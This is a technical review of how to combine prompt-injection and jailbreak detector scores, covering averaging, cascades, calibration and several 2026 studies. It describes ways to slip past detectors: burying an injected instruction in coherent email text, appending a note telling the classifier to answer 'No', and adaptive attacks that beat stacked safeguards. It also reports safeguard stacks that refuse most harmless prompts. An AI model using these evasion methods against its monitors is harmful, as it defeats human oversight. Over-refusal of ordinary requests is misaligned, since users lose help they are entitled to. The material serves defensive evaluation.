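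The same case shows how a detector that works well alone can work badly in an average. With its threshold of 0.004, the larger Prompt Guard caught 78% of those 60 attacks, though it also flagged 14.5% of the clean documents. It gives a typical attack a score of 0.09, which is far above 0.004, so it blocks the document. When scores are averaged and the threshold is 0.5, the same 0.09 pulls the average strongly toward letting the document through.

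Biswas traced some of the misses to the text around the hidden instruction. The ProtectAI detector gave harmless-sounding instructions a mean score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. The mean score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around an instruction, but 0.600 with the same amount of neutral filler, so length doesn't explain the drop. An attacker can therefore easily lower the score by putting the instruction in a normal-looking email. The injections that the detectors missed succeeded against two small chat models about as often as the ones the detectors caught.

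Biswas appended a note to about 210 attacks, telling the classifier that the text was verified as safe and that it should answer "No". The prompted model's mean score fell from 0.049 to 0.017. The mean scores of two trained detectors rose, from 0.029 to 0.353 for the larger Prompt Guard and from 0.18 to 0.67 for the ProtectAI detector, presumably because the note itself looks like an injection. That kind of disagreement is useful in an average. However, these detectors are small encoders that don't follow instructions. A chat model with an adapter is still a chat model, so the note might lower both the base model's score and the adapted model's.

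### How a confident miss pulls the average down

Let t be the threshold on the mean. The service blocks a prompt only if

p_base ≥ 2t − p_tuned

At a threshold of 0.5, if the tuned score is 0.30, the base score has to be at least 0.70 for the input to be blocked. If the tuned score is 0.01, the base score has to be at least 0.99. If the threshold t is above 0.5, any tuned score below 2t − 1 makes blocking impossible, because the base score can't exceed 1. The rule is symmetrical, so a very low base score can also prevent blocking when the tuned model correctly gives a high score.

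*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic numbers for this formula. It tests several prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 inputs, 88% of them attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger Prompt Guard model missed 93.2% of the attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, prompted to state a probability, missed 17.1%. So on at least 76% of the attacks, Prompt Guard was wrong and GPT-5.5 was right. Averaging their scores looks very promising here, although Lan and colleagues did not try it.

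The attacks that Prompt Guard missed had a mean score of 0.011. A temperature fitted on 2,000 other examples raised this to 0.287. For each of these two values, the table shows what a second model would have to score for the two models' average to reach various thresholds.

| Threshold on the mean | Score needed, without temperature | Score needed, with temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
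| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | impossible | 0.91 |

The temperature changed none of Prompt Guard's own decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so Prompt Guard still missed the same attacks. If its score had been averaged with a second model's, the temperature would have lowered the score the second model needed for the average to flag one of those attacks from 0.99 to 0.71.

Temperature scaling also raised the scores of harmless prompts. One of the four collections in the test, NotInject, has only harmless prompts that contain words typical of an attack. Its calibration error rose from 0.070 to 0.295, and this error equals the mean score because none of the prompts are attacks. So after scaling, the average harmless prompt in that collection scored slightly higher than the average missed attack (0.295 and 0.287). A lower threshold on the two models' mean score would catch more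 attacks only if the second model could tell such prompts from attacks.

The temperature also worsened calibration on TensorTrust, a collection of attacks written by people. Prompt Guard had recognised most of these, with a mean score of 0.82, and the temperature lowered that to 0.66. Calibration improved on the other two collections. No single temperature could have suited all four, because the scores were too low on some attacks and about right on others.

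Training a model to give calibrated probabilities doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lan and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that its developer, TypeSafe, says it trained to do this. Jev's calibration error was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for Prompt Guard with a temperature, and it missed 64.9% of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5. The calibration errors are large partly because attacks make up 88% of the data, so they aren't estimates for normal traffic.

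Confident misses are an even bigger problem for a cascade than for an average, because they never reach the cascade's second model, while an average always runs both. Lan and colleagues sent the least certain inputs to GPT-5.5 and gradually increased the share. To reduce missed attacks to 1%, they had to send it more than 91.8% of all inputs, whichever detector came first, and the combined system then blocked over 40% of the harmless inputs. Majhi and colleagues had the same problem with their counting classifiers, which passed 72% of attacks from the new sources too confidently to trigger a second check. A cascade that sent 20% of prompts on to Mamba had an F1 of 0.573, compared with 0.981 for Mamba alone.

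### A good order on the wrong scale

The prompted Qwen model in Biswas's tests scored hijacks higher than clean documents 91% of the time, much more often than the trained detectors did. But it still missed 80.5% of hijacks because its scores had dropped, leaving the fixed threshold too high. A service using that model alone could lower the threshold and recover most of the missed detections.

Averaging makes the shrinkage harder to undo. Suppose a base model gives a hijack a score of 0.01 and a clean document 0.0001. The odds differ by a factor of 100, which is strong evidence, but the base model raises the hijack's average score by only 0.005 relative to the clean document's. Ordinary variation in the tuned model's scores will be larger than that. Dividing the base model's logits by 5 changes its scores to 0.285 and 0.137, which raises its contribution to the difference between the averages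 to about 0.07. Platt scaling could do more because it can also move both scores up, but only if the service has examples of this kind to fit it on.

Averaging the logits avoids the problem, because a 100-fold change in the odds shifts the average by the same amount whether the scores are low or high. This is an argument against the ordinary mean, which seemed the safer default earlier because a single extreme score can't outweigh everything else. The better choice depends on how the two models fail. The logit mean should work better if the base model ranks new attacks well but gives them all tiny scores. The ordinary mean should work better if the tuned model scores a few new attacks near 0 while the base model scores them high. A service can test both rules on the same saved scores with very little extra work.

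### Thresholds on real traffic

A threshold can also fail on harmless prompts, even when the detector's scores still rank them reasonably well. The ProtectAI detector's threshold was supposed to flag 1% of harmless inputs, but it flagged 39.7% of the clean documents and 46.0% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. The prompted Qwen model, with a threshold set the same way, flagged 0.1% of the clean documents but 8.8% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak collection.

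Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied this with harmless prompts from real users. Their detectors use the internal states or gradients of the chat model itself to find signs of a jailbreak, rather than a guard model, but they also produce a score that needs a threshold. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal states with those of 1,600 stored examples. With a threshold set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the chat model. Real users write shorter, stranger and messier prompts than people who write examples for a dataset, which probably explains much of the difference.

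Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false positive rates under control, but it also revealed types of attack that the detectors mostly missed. The detectors still had a high AUROC on some of these types because AUROC covers the whole range of false positive rates, most of which no service would accept. In a test by Lan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the highest AUROC, 0.897, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs, it caught only 8.4% of attacks. Jev had a lower AUROC, 0.871, but caught 12.5%.

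Tehabsim and colleagues also changed some of the stored examples that MTK uses for comparison. Adding examples of one type of attack could improve detection of that type but worsen it for others, even after they reset the threshold. Choosing an adapter's training data may involve a similar trade-off, so retraining on the latest attack could make the adapter miss older attacks it had learned to detect, with little change in overall accuracy.

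Averaging doesn't remove any of this, though two errors can partly cancel. If a new kind of harmless prompt raises the tuned model's scores by 0.2 and lowers the base model's by 0.1, the mean rises by only 0.05. If both rise by 0.2, so does the mean, and the service blocks far more customers than planned. The bank in the earlier example would do better to set its threshold on a sample of its own customers' questions, with any attacks removed by hand, than on a public dataset. It should then measure recall separately for each type of attack it worries about, since overall recall can be good even when one type gets through almost every time.

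## Experiments that combine safety scores

No direct test of the method appears to have been published, so the best evidence comes from experiments that combined safety scores in other ways. The experiments most similar to averaging a base model's and its adapter's scores used one stored model for every score, while the least similar combined the outputs of unrelated models.

The value of each result depends on how the researchers tested it. A combination can perform better than its average member but worse than its best one, which a service could run alone. Choosing a threshold on the test prompts makes any method look better than it is. A combined score can catch more attacks by blocking more prompts of every kind, so researchers should compare recall at the same false positive rate. A gain on familiar prompts helps a service little if its tuned model already handles them well.

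### Two classifiers on one frozen model

The detector that Hazimeh and colleagues built for diffusion language models is the most similar in form, since both of its scores come from one frozen model. They also tested each of the two classifiers alone. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on LLaDA-8B. The last row instead gives the percentage of refusals on the 180 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

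| | Prompt classifier | Reply classifier | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine attacks | 11.3 | 11.6 | 3.3 |
| PAIR | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| ReNeLLM | 23.3 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
| DIJA | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 12.2 | 20.0 | 15.6 |

In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model answers it. ReNeLLM hides the request inside code, a table or a story. DIJA mixes text with masked positions, which a diffusion model fills in with harmful content.

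The two classifiers are about equally good overall and fail on different attacks, which is when averaging should help most. On DIJA, the reply classifier alone would have done slightly better than the averaged score, but it would have let through 30% of the PAIR attacks.

However, much of the benefit comes from one attack, DIJA. On the other eight, the average lowers the success rate from the prompt classifier's 4.8% to 2.7%. DIJA exploits the way diffusion models write, so an ordinary chat model and its adapter wouldn't disagree for the same reason.

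The average also refused more harmless prompts than the prompt classifier. The undefended model already refuses 12.2% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming. The prompt classifier added no refusals to these, and the average added six. On ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, refusals rose from 0.37% to 0.74%. A lower threshold on the prompt classifier would probably have stopped some more attacks with a similar increase in refusals, but six extra refusals seem unlikely to account for a 55-point improvement on DIJA.

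On another model, Dream-7B, ReNeLLM attacks succeeded 88.9% of the time against the prompt classifier and 100% of the time against the reply classifier. Averaging the two classifiers' scores reduced the success rate only to 87.2%, because there were almost no correct scores to average.

A base model and its tuned version may share more errors than these two classifiers do. Hazimeh and colleagues trained both classifiers on the same 2,048 examples, but the classifiers read different positions. The base and tuned models read the same prompt and differ only in their training.

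### One untuned model, fifteen wordings

The base model's score depends partly on how the service words its question. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) measured this effect in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* by asking seven untuned models that read images and text to label inputs as safe or unsafe. For each input, they used 15 wordings with the same task and labels, and computed the score from the logits of the two labels, as a service would with its base model.

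The wording made a large difference. The standard deviation of an input's 15 scores averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An input that scored 0.7 with one wording could easily score 0.4 with another. The scores were also overconfident. With a typical wording, average confidence was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points above accuracy, and answering 0.5 every time would have given a lower log loss.

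Averaging the 15 scores gave a lower log loss than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations, even though Weng and colleagues chose that wording using the test labels. Mathematically, the average is guaranteed only to do no worse than a typical wording. Averaging three wordings typically achieved 60% of the improvement that all 15 gave over a single wording, and averaging five achieved 76%.

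But averaging may have helped mainly by reducing overconfidence, and a service with labelled examples can do that in a single pass. To test this, Weng and colleagues used labels from the UnsafeBench benchmark to choose a wording and a calibration method together. They calibrated the 15-wording mean in the same way, then tested everything on a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, without refitting. The table gives the log loss averaged over the seven models.

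| | UnsafeBench (familiar) | HoliSafe-Bench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 wordings, uncalibrated | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| One wording, calibrated | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Mean of 15 wordings, calibrated | 0.566 | 0.651 |

The calibrated single wording did better than the calibrated mean for all seven models on UnsafeBench, but the mean did better for six of the seven on HoliSafe-Bench. Similarly, in Kumar and colleagues' experiments with image models, the benefit of averaging was clearest when the data changed. However, the UnsafeBench and HoliSafe-Bench results cover only one change of benchmark, and their averaged scores come from different wordings of a question to one model.

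Even the better score was not very informative on the second benchmark. Giving every input a score of 0.403, the share of unsafe examples in the UnsafeBench training data, resulted in a log loss of 0.685, almost as good as that of the calibrated single wording.

Weng and colleagues also tested using the scores to block inputs. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless inputs in the UnsafeBench training data. On HoliSafe-Bench, the same thresholds flagged 17.4% of harmless inputs with the calibrated mean and 19.5% with the calibrated single wording, so averaging only slightly reduced the increase in false positives.

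They then compared the uncalibrated scores at equal false positive rates, using the test labels to match the rates. This time they chose the single wording for its recall at the target rate. On UnsafeBench, the single wording caught more unsafe inputs than the mean did at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On HoliSafe-Bench, the mean caught more at 5% and 10% but fewer at 1%. So a service that can tolerate very few false alarms might gain nothing from the average, even on unfamiliar inputs.

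For two of the seven models, the base model wording with the lowest log loss ranked safe inputs above unsafe ones more often than the reverse, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37 on the training data. Their log loss was low because their scores were less extreme, so their many mistakes added less to the loss. A service should compare wordings by AUROC, or by log loss after calibration. Otherwise it could choose a base score that makes the average worse.

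### Averaging tuned versions of one model

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a procedure much like Kumar and colleagues' on a safety classifier. Their classifier has 124 million parameters and labels Polish text in five categories (hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm). They trained a second version with more weight on examples from rare categories, fitted a temperature for each category in both versions, and averaged the two versions' probabilities.

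The first test of the average used Gadzi Język, a collection of 520 adversarial prompts. Micro-F1, which pools the decisions from all five categories, rose from 0.929 for the base model to 0.933. Macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight, fell from 0.712 to 0.660. The Brier score improved from 0.075 to 0.070, so the two models' safety scores differed enough to offset the adapter's worse Brier score of 0.093.

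The gain in micro-F1 is too small to mean much. About 97% of the prompts belong to the crime category, so labelling every prompt as crime and nothing else scores 0.910. The macro-F1 isn't reliable either, because only four prompts count as vulgar. Górski and colleagues report that their lead over a rival guard became more statistically significant with the average, but that test doesn't compare the average with their own single model.

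They then tried four other Polish test sets. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Original version | Second version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck-PL | 0.644 | 0.613 | 0.645 |
| KLEJ CBD | 0.671 | 0.687 | 0.671 |
| BAN-PL | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.667 |
| PolyGuard-PL | 0.562 | 0.511 | 0.517 |

The average scored the same as the original version on two sets, differed by 0.001 on a third, and did worse on the fourth. It didn't help even on KLEJ CBD, a cyberbullying test where the second version was better than the original. Górski and colleagues explain that, with thresholds set on validation data, the average made nearly the same decisions as the original version. A second pass isn't worth the extra computation when it changes almost no decisions.

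Their results also show how hard it is to choose members using familiar data. They trained a third version that summarises the text differently. On validation data, the original, second and third versions had macro-F1 scores of 0.911, 0.914 and 0.914, with the third very slightly ahead of the second. On Gadzi Język the order reversed, with scores of 0.699, 0.656 and 0.606. (The original's 0.699 differs from the 0.712 above because the two tests split the prompts differently.) Averaging all three also gave a lower macro-F1 than the original alone.

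Their calibration data caused a separate problem because Gadzi Język contains almost no safe text. When they fitted temperatures and thresholds on part of it, the classifier classified every safe text they tested as crime. Refitting on a mixture that included safe text cut the false positive rate to 5.5%, but lowered macro-F1 on the adversarial prompts to 0.496. A service that calibrates only on attacks would probably have the same problem, whether it uses one model or an average.

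#### Copies trained on different attacks

The Polish versions were trained on the same examples. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned nine copies of the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2, each on a different dataset. Their system, BAGEL, picks several copies at random for each prompt and averages their scores. An optional router, another small language model, predicts which copy suits the prompt best and ensures that it is included. The test prompts come from five sources that Hassan and colleagues did not use for training or calibration.

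| F1 by number of copies averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copies | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.764 |
| Router's choice plus random copies | 0.747 | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.764 |

Averaging helped on unfamiliar sources when compared with a randomly chosen copy, rather than the best one. This comparison doesn't show whether averaging nine copies beats the single copy a service would otherwise have picked. Averaging two random copies was no better than using one.

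The router's results suggest that averaging can dilute a specialist's score. Averaging three copies, including the router's choice, worked slightly better than averaging all nine. Hassan and colleagues then trained a tenth copy on WildJailbreak and tested the system on other prompts from that collection. When the system used only the copy that the router picked, F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The improvement shrank as the system averaged in more copies. A service with a base model and an adapter could similarly use the tuned model alone when a prompt closely resembles its training data, and the average otherwise. It would need a reliable way to identify those prompts, which an attacker could also try to fool.

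Before averaging, Hassan and colleagues line up the copies' thresholds. If a copy works best at a threshold τ, its score p becomes

p′ = p − τ + 0.5

The system flags a prompt if the mean of these adjusted scores is at least 0.5. This simple rule can give copies with low thresholds more influence when they score a prompt as an attack than when they score it as harmless. For a copy with a threshold of 0.1, the adjusted score ranges from 0.4 to 1.4. One such copy with a raw score of 1 (certain attack) would outweigh eight others with the same threshold and raw scores of 0 (certainly harmless). Platt scaling avoids this because its scores stay between 0 and 1.

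Hassan and colleagues also ran the original Prompt Guard without further training, but only as a separate baseline. Adding its score to a tuned copy's would have come close to the missing test, though not matched it exactly, because Meta had already trained Prompt Guard to detect attacks.

### Which judges to combine

A service could also average scores from unrelated models. Le, Goh and Tang tested this with five prompted models at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026). Their 929 test prompts were 770 harmless ones from public service chatbots and 159 automatically generated attacks. Each model gave a verdict with low, medium or high confidence. The researchers converted each combination of verdict and confidence to one of six scores from 0 to 1, then took a weighted average of the models' scores.

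The weights and the threshold were chosen by cross-validation, which means fitting them on four fifths of the prompts, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth has been used for testing. The best single judge, GPT-5.1, had an F1 of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised this to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901.

Le and colleagues conclude that larger teams are more likely to do worse, because none of the five four-judge teams beat the best three-judge team drawn from its own members. That is a demanding standard, since the best of several smaller teams scores highest partly by luck. Their published F1 scores give a different result when each team is compared with its best single judge.

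| Judges in team | Teams tested | Beat best smaller team | Beat best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Three | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Four | 5 | 0 | 4 |

So adding judges didn't make a team less likely to beat its best member. The choice of judges mattered more. All seven teams with both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-5.1 alone, compared with three of the seven teams that had GPT-5.1 but not GPT-5 mini.

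A judge's own accuracy didn't predict how much it would help when combined with another judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was the weakest of the five at 0.843, but adding it to GPT-5.1 raised F1 by 0.002, while adding the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash lowered F1 by 0.004. Those differences are tiny, but the largest gain for any pair was only 0.024. As the theory would suggest, it came from two judges with almost identical scores on their own, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

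GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini also come from one developer and still worked well together, which is mildly encouraging for combining a base model with its adapter. But an automated process used GPT-4o to write and judge the attacks, which may have made them easier or harder for OpenAI's models in particular. Waibl and colleagues found a similar problem when a Mistral model wrote some of their test prompts.

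In principle, a weighted average can always match its best judge. Suppose a pair gives its best judge a weight of 0.9. One step in that judge's score moves the average by 0.18, while the other judge can move it by at most 0.1, so a suitable threshold reproduces the best judge's decisions exactly. Yet 11 of the 25 teams scored below their best judge, probably because their weights and thresholds suited the prompts used to fit them better than the held-out test prompts. With only 159 attacks, an increase from 0.880 to 0.896 corresponds to about five fewer errors, so a few unusual prompts can change which weights look best.

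Fitted weights, which had already done badly on unfamiliar images, could thus lose to a single judge even on prompts from the same source.

#### Majority votes

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, used votes rather than scores and judged replies rather than prompts, so their experiment is further from the method. But they avoided picking a favourable team by testing all 20 possible teams of three from six small models. Each team judged about 5,000 replies from each of five chat models, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two of the team's models labelled it harmful. The main comparison was with three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which voted under the same rule.

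The table shows two of the five chat models. The figures for the mixed teams are medians across all 20.

| | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, mixed teams | 52.5% | 43.6% | 3.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, three copies | 43.6% | 49.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, mixed teams | 23.1% | 49.5% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, three copies | 32.8% | 37.9% | 4.8% |

Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. Chen and colleagues argue that the mixed teams' higher precision on GLM-4-9B isn't simply a result of stricter judging, but recall also fell by six points. On Qwen3-14B, the mixed teams caught more harmful replies but raised more than twice as many false alarms. In both cases, the mixed teams may just be at a different point on the same trade-off between catching harmful replies and avoiding false alarms. Their F1 scores were also lower, at 42.2% against 46.4% for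 GLM-4-9B and 29.6% against 35.2% for Qwen3-14B.

The choice of judges also mattered on a larger GLM model. The mixed teams' median precision was 28.7%, only about five points above that of the three Llama copies. But the middle half of the mixed teams ranged from 22.6% to 46.5%, so picking a different team could affect precision much more than mixing models.

The number of votes was still a useful guide to risk, because the share of harmful replies rose with each additional vote. But three yes-or-no votes allow only four levels, far fewer than an average of scores allows.

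### When a high F1 means little

The studies report F1 more often than any other measure, but its meaning depends heavily on the share of test prompts that are attacks. If that share is q, a guard that flags every prompt has an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.89 when 80% of the prompts are attacks and 0.18 when 10% are.

On Hassan and colleagues' main test set, flagging every prompt gives an F1 score of 0.886, above BAGEL's best of 0.772. Hassan and colleagues point out this problem with F1 and also report balanced accuracy, where flagging every prompt scores 50%. BAGEL's balanced accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 75.1% for ShieldGemma, a single guard with 2 billion parameters. With the router, BAGEL missed 32.5% of attacks and flagged 28.8% of harmless prompts. At least 19% of the harmless test prompts imitate jailbreaks, so BAGEL's false positive rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

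BAGEL's false positive rate was even higher on whole conversations. Hassan and colleagues tested the copies on 2,400 conversations, about half of them attacks spread over several turns. The average of five copies flagged 74.8% of the harmless conversations. Averaging nine reduced this to 50.8% and raised F1 from 0.660 to 0.704, compared with about 0.67 for flagging every conversation. The thresholds came from single prompts and clearly didn't suit whole conversations.

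In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) also tuned the threshold on the test set. Their guard averages the probabilities from three small neural networks, each with about 15 million parameters. One network raises few false alarms, and another is tuned to catch more attacks. The third sorts prompts into 15 classes, but the average uses only its probability that a prompt isn't harmless.

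The guard reached an F1 of 0.92 on 50 prompts written by a language model, using the threshold that Neves and colleagues found worked best on those same prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was only 0.77. The best single network scored 0.87, which differs from the guard's best score by only a few prompts on such a small set. They describe the test as a feasibility check and acknowledge that some of the prompts may resemble publicly known attacks.

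On a separate set of 200 prompts, which the paper calls a blind test, the guard's F1 was 0.714. But the threshold was also chosen on this set, and at that threshold the guard flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Half of the 200 prompts appear to be harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667. One of the three networks, tested alone, also scored 0.667.

AUROC is better evidence that the average helped. The average scored 0.747, compared with 0.650 for that same network. With about 100 prompts of each kind, each value has a standard error of almost 0.04, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Neves and colleagues don't list results on this set for the other two networks, either of which might have done better. A single prompted Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.864, although they caution that its AUROC isn't strictly comparable. The Llama model also takes far longer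 to run on an ordinary processor.

### How the studies compare

The table applies the same four tests to each study. "New sources" means prompts from collections or attack methods that the researchers didn't use for training or calibration.

| Study | Compared with best single member? | Threshold set on separate data? | Equal false positive rates? | Did the gain hold on new sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
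| Hazimeh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but much smaller without DIJA |
| Weng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate comparison using test labels | Partly: yes at 5% and 10%, no at 1% |
| Górski and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hassan and colleagues | No, with a random member | Yes | No | Yes, over a random member |
| Le and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by cross-validation | No | Not tested |
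| Chen and colleagues | No, with three copies of one judge | No threshold, only a majority vote | No | Not tested |
| Neves and colleagues | Only partly on the blind set | No | No | AUROC improved over one member |

Only Weng and colleagues compared recall at equal false positive rates. Their average had a lower log loss than the best wording almost everywhere, but in this comparison it caught fewer unsafe inputs than a well-chosen wording when the inputs were familiar. Researchers could make the same comparison for the other studies that averaged scores, using only the saved scores and labels.

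## Combined detectors against attackers who adapt

Most of the experiments that combined safety scores used fixed prompts, so they may overstate the gain against attackers who adapt. The attacks in a fixed test set were collected before the service chose its detectors, whereas a real attacker can change a prompt after each refusal and keep trying. Two detectors that fail on different prompts in the test set look strong together, but the attacker needs only one prompt that gets past both.

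An attacker who knows about a defence and adapts to it can sharply reduce how many harmful requests a single detector catches. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a small classifier that reads a chat model's internal states. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts and blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests, but after an automated attack adapted the prompts to the classifier, it blocked none of 300. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports an attack aimed at each of several guards in turn, using 50 harmful prompts. WildGuard flagged 11, the other existing guards flagged at most one each, and the paper's own detector flagged 24.

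Research on image classifiers suggests that combining detectors may add little protection against attackers who know how they work. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) used knowledge of how three combined defences worked to defeat all of them. One of these defences combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. Getting past all three detectors took changes to the image almost as small as those needed to get past the strongest one alone.

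Combining detectors can still help a little. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023), four image detectors had AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.36 under adaptive attack, which means they usually ranked attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.55, but that is barely better than guessing, and catching 95% of the attacks meant flagging 73% of the clean images.

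### The chance that both detectors miss

Suppose a service blocks a prompt when either of two detectors flags it. An attack then gets through only if both miss it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same inputs. The chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each detector misses 20% of attacks and the misses are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.62, about 14% do (0.04 + 0.62 × 0.16). The second detector still helps, but less than half as much as it would if the misses were independent.

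Misses can be correlated even when the detectors have nothing in common. Suppose neither detector misses any of the easier half of attacks, and each misses 40% of the harder half, independently of the other. Each detector then misses 20% of all attacks, and both miss 8%, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. The correlation is 0.25, and all of it comes from some attacks being harder to catch than others.

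The formula holds for one mix of attacks. An attacker who focuses on prompts that both detectors tend to miss can raise both miss rates and change the correlation, so values from a fixed test set may not apply for long.

The formula also doesn't describe averaging, because one very low score can offset a high one. With a threshold of 0.5, the average is harder to evade than the tuned model alone when the base score is above 0.5, and easier when it is below.

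Under the either-flags rule, a low score can't cancel a high one, but the rule blocks more harmless prompts. If a service raised the rule's thresholds until its false positive rate matched the mean's, the mean might do better against fixed attacks, but perhaps not against an attacker who can push one score close to zero.

### Seven safeguards around one chat model

Security advice often recommends several layers of defence on the assumption that they make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested that assumption with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training. Five of them are an 8B guard model, two small classifiers that read the chat model's internal states, and two filters for unusual text. The other two act on the chat model itself: a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that alters several copies of the prompt and votes on the replies.

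Safeguards can "fail together" in several senses. Two safeguards may be vulnerable on the same harmful requests, even though a different prompt gets past each one. They may both miss the same prompt, which is the sense the formula requires. Or an attacker may get past the whole stack at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that none of these determines the others, so they measure each separately.

An automated attack was run three times on 100 harmful requests against each safeguard and against the model with no safeguard. Two runs against the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get an answer to. Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was 0.026 above the undefended level, far less than the variation between runs. Accounting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of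 the average correlation.

No pair of safeguards shared measurably more failures than two runs of the attack with no defence in place. But that doesn't make the safeguards diverse, because their correlations were well above zero and most were not detectably lower than the undefended level.

The six pairs that include the guard had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. The guard failed on 3% of attempts and one of the text filters on 72%. With miss rates that far apart, the correlation can't exceed about 0.11, the value measured for that pair, even if every request that gets past the guard also gets past the filter. A low correlation can therefore arise simply because one detector is much stronger than the other, and a service that compares a base model with its tuned version could easily mistake it for real diversity.

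Most of the safeguards blocked almost none of the shared prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, all produced by the attack. The guard blocked 786. The two text filters and the two internal-state classifiers blocked between 0 and 30 each, and passed on the chat model's own reply for the rest. Two of them blocked nothing, so their correlation was 1.00. The filters' and classifiers' thresholds, which flagged about 1% of ordinary instructions, were too high to catch most of the adapted prompts.

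#### The assembled stack

The full stack, which includes the guard, let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone. That difference is too small to be meaningful, so the researchers also attacked a stack of the other six detectors.

| Attack success on Vicuna-7B | |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% |
| Best of the six alone | 65% |
| Six together, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
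| Six together, measured | 57% |

The prediction is the number of requests on which all six safeguards failed when attacked one at a time. Adding the other five safeguards to the best one helped less than half as much as predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair stopped more attacks than its stronger member did alone.

The combined stack also refused more harmless prompts than predicted. On 60 of 100 harmless prompts, at least one safeguard led to a refusal when tested alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. It also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench. The researchers attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that act on the chat model, because these change its input or how the system picks a reply, and their effects combine. Averaging two scores for the same unaltered prompt shouldn't cause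 this kind of interaction.

The tests were repeated on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. None of 300 attacks got past the full stack, but it also refused every harmless prompt. Without the guard, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, although the predicted rate was 1.3%. Against the best member alone, 5.3% succeeded.

#### A second kind of attack

The guard cut attack success from 74% to 3%, which made it look like the only safeguard worth keeping. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different kind of automated attack with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

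| Attack success on Vicuna-7B | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Altered copies and voting | 65% | 19% |
| Internal states, middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The second attack was much weaker than the first against everything except the guard, against which it succeeded about six times as often. According to the researchers, this is because the first attack produces prompts that look like jailbreaks, which the guard recognises well, while the second produces prompts that look harmless.

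This matters for an average because a service might use one kind of attack to choose the average's members or their weights. Choosing weights using the first attack would have favoured putting nearly all the weight on the guard. Against the second, the guard did no better than the voting method, but so few of those attacks succeeded even without a defence that the comparison is weak evidence about the best weights.

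Both chat models are small and several years old, and an automated grader decided whether most attacks had succeeded. One of the researchers checked 618 of the hardest replies without seeing the grades and counted more successes than the grades showed. This changed the exact rates but not the finding about pairs.

### Disagreement as an alarm

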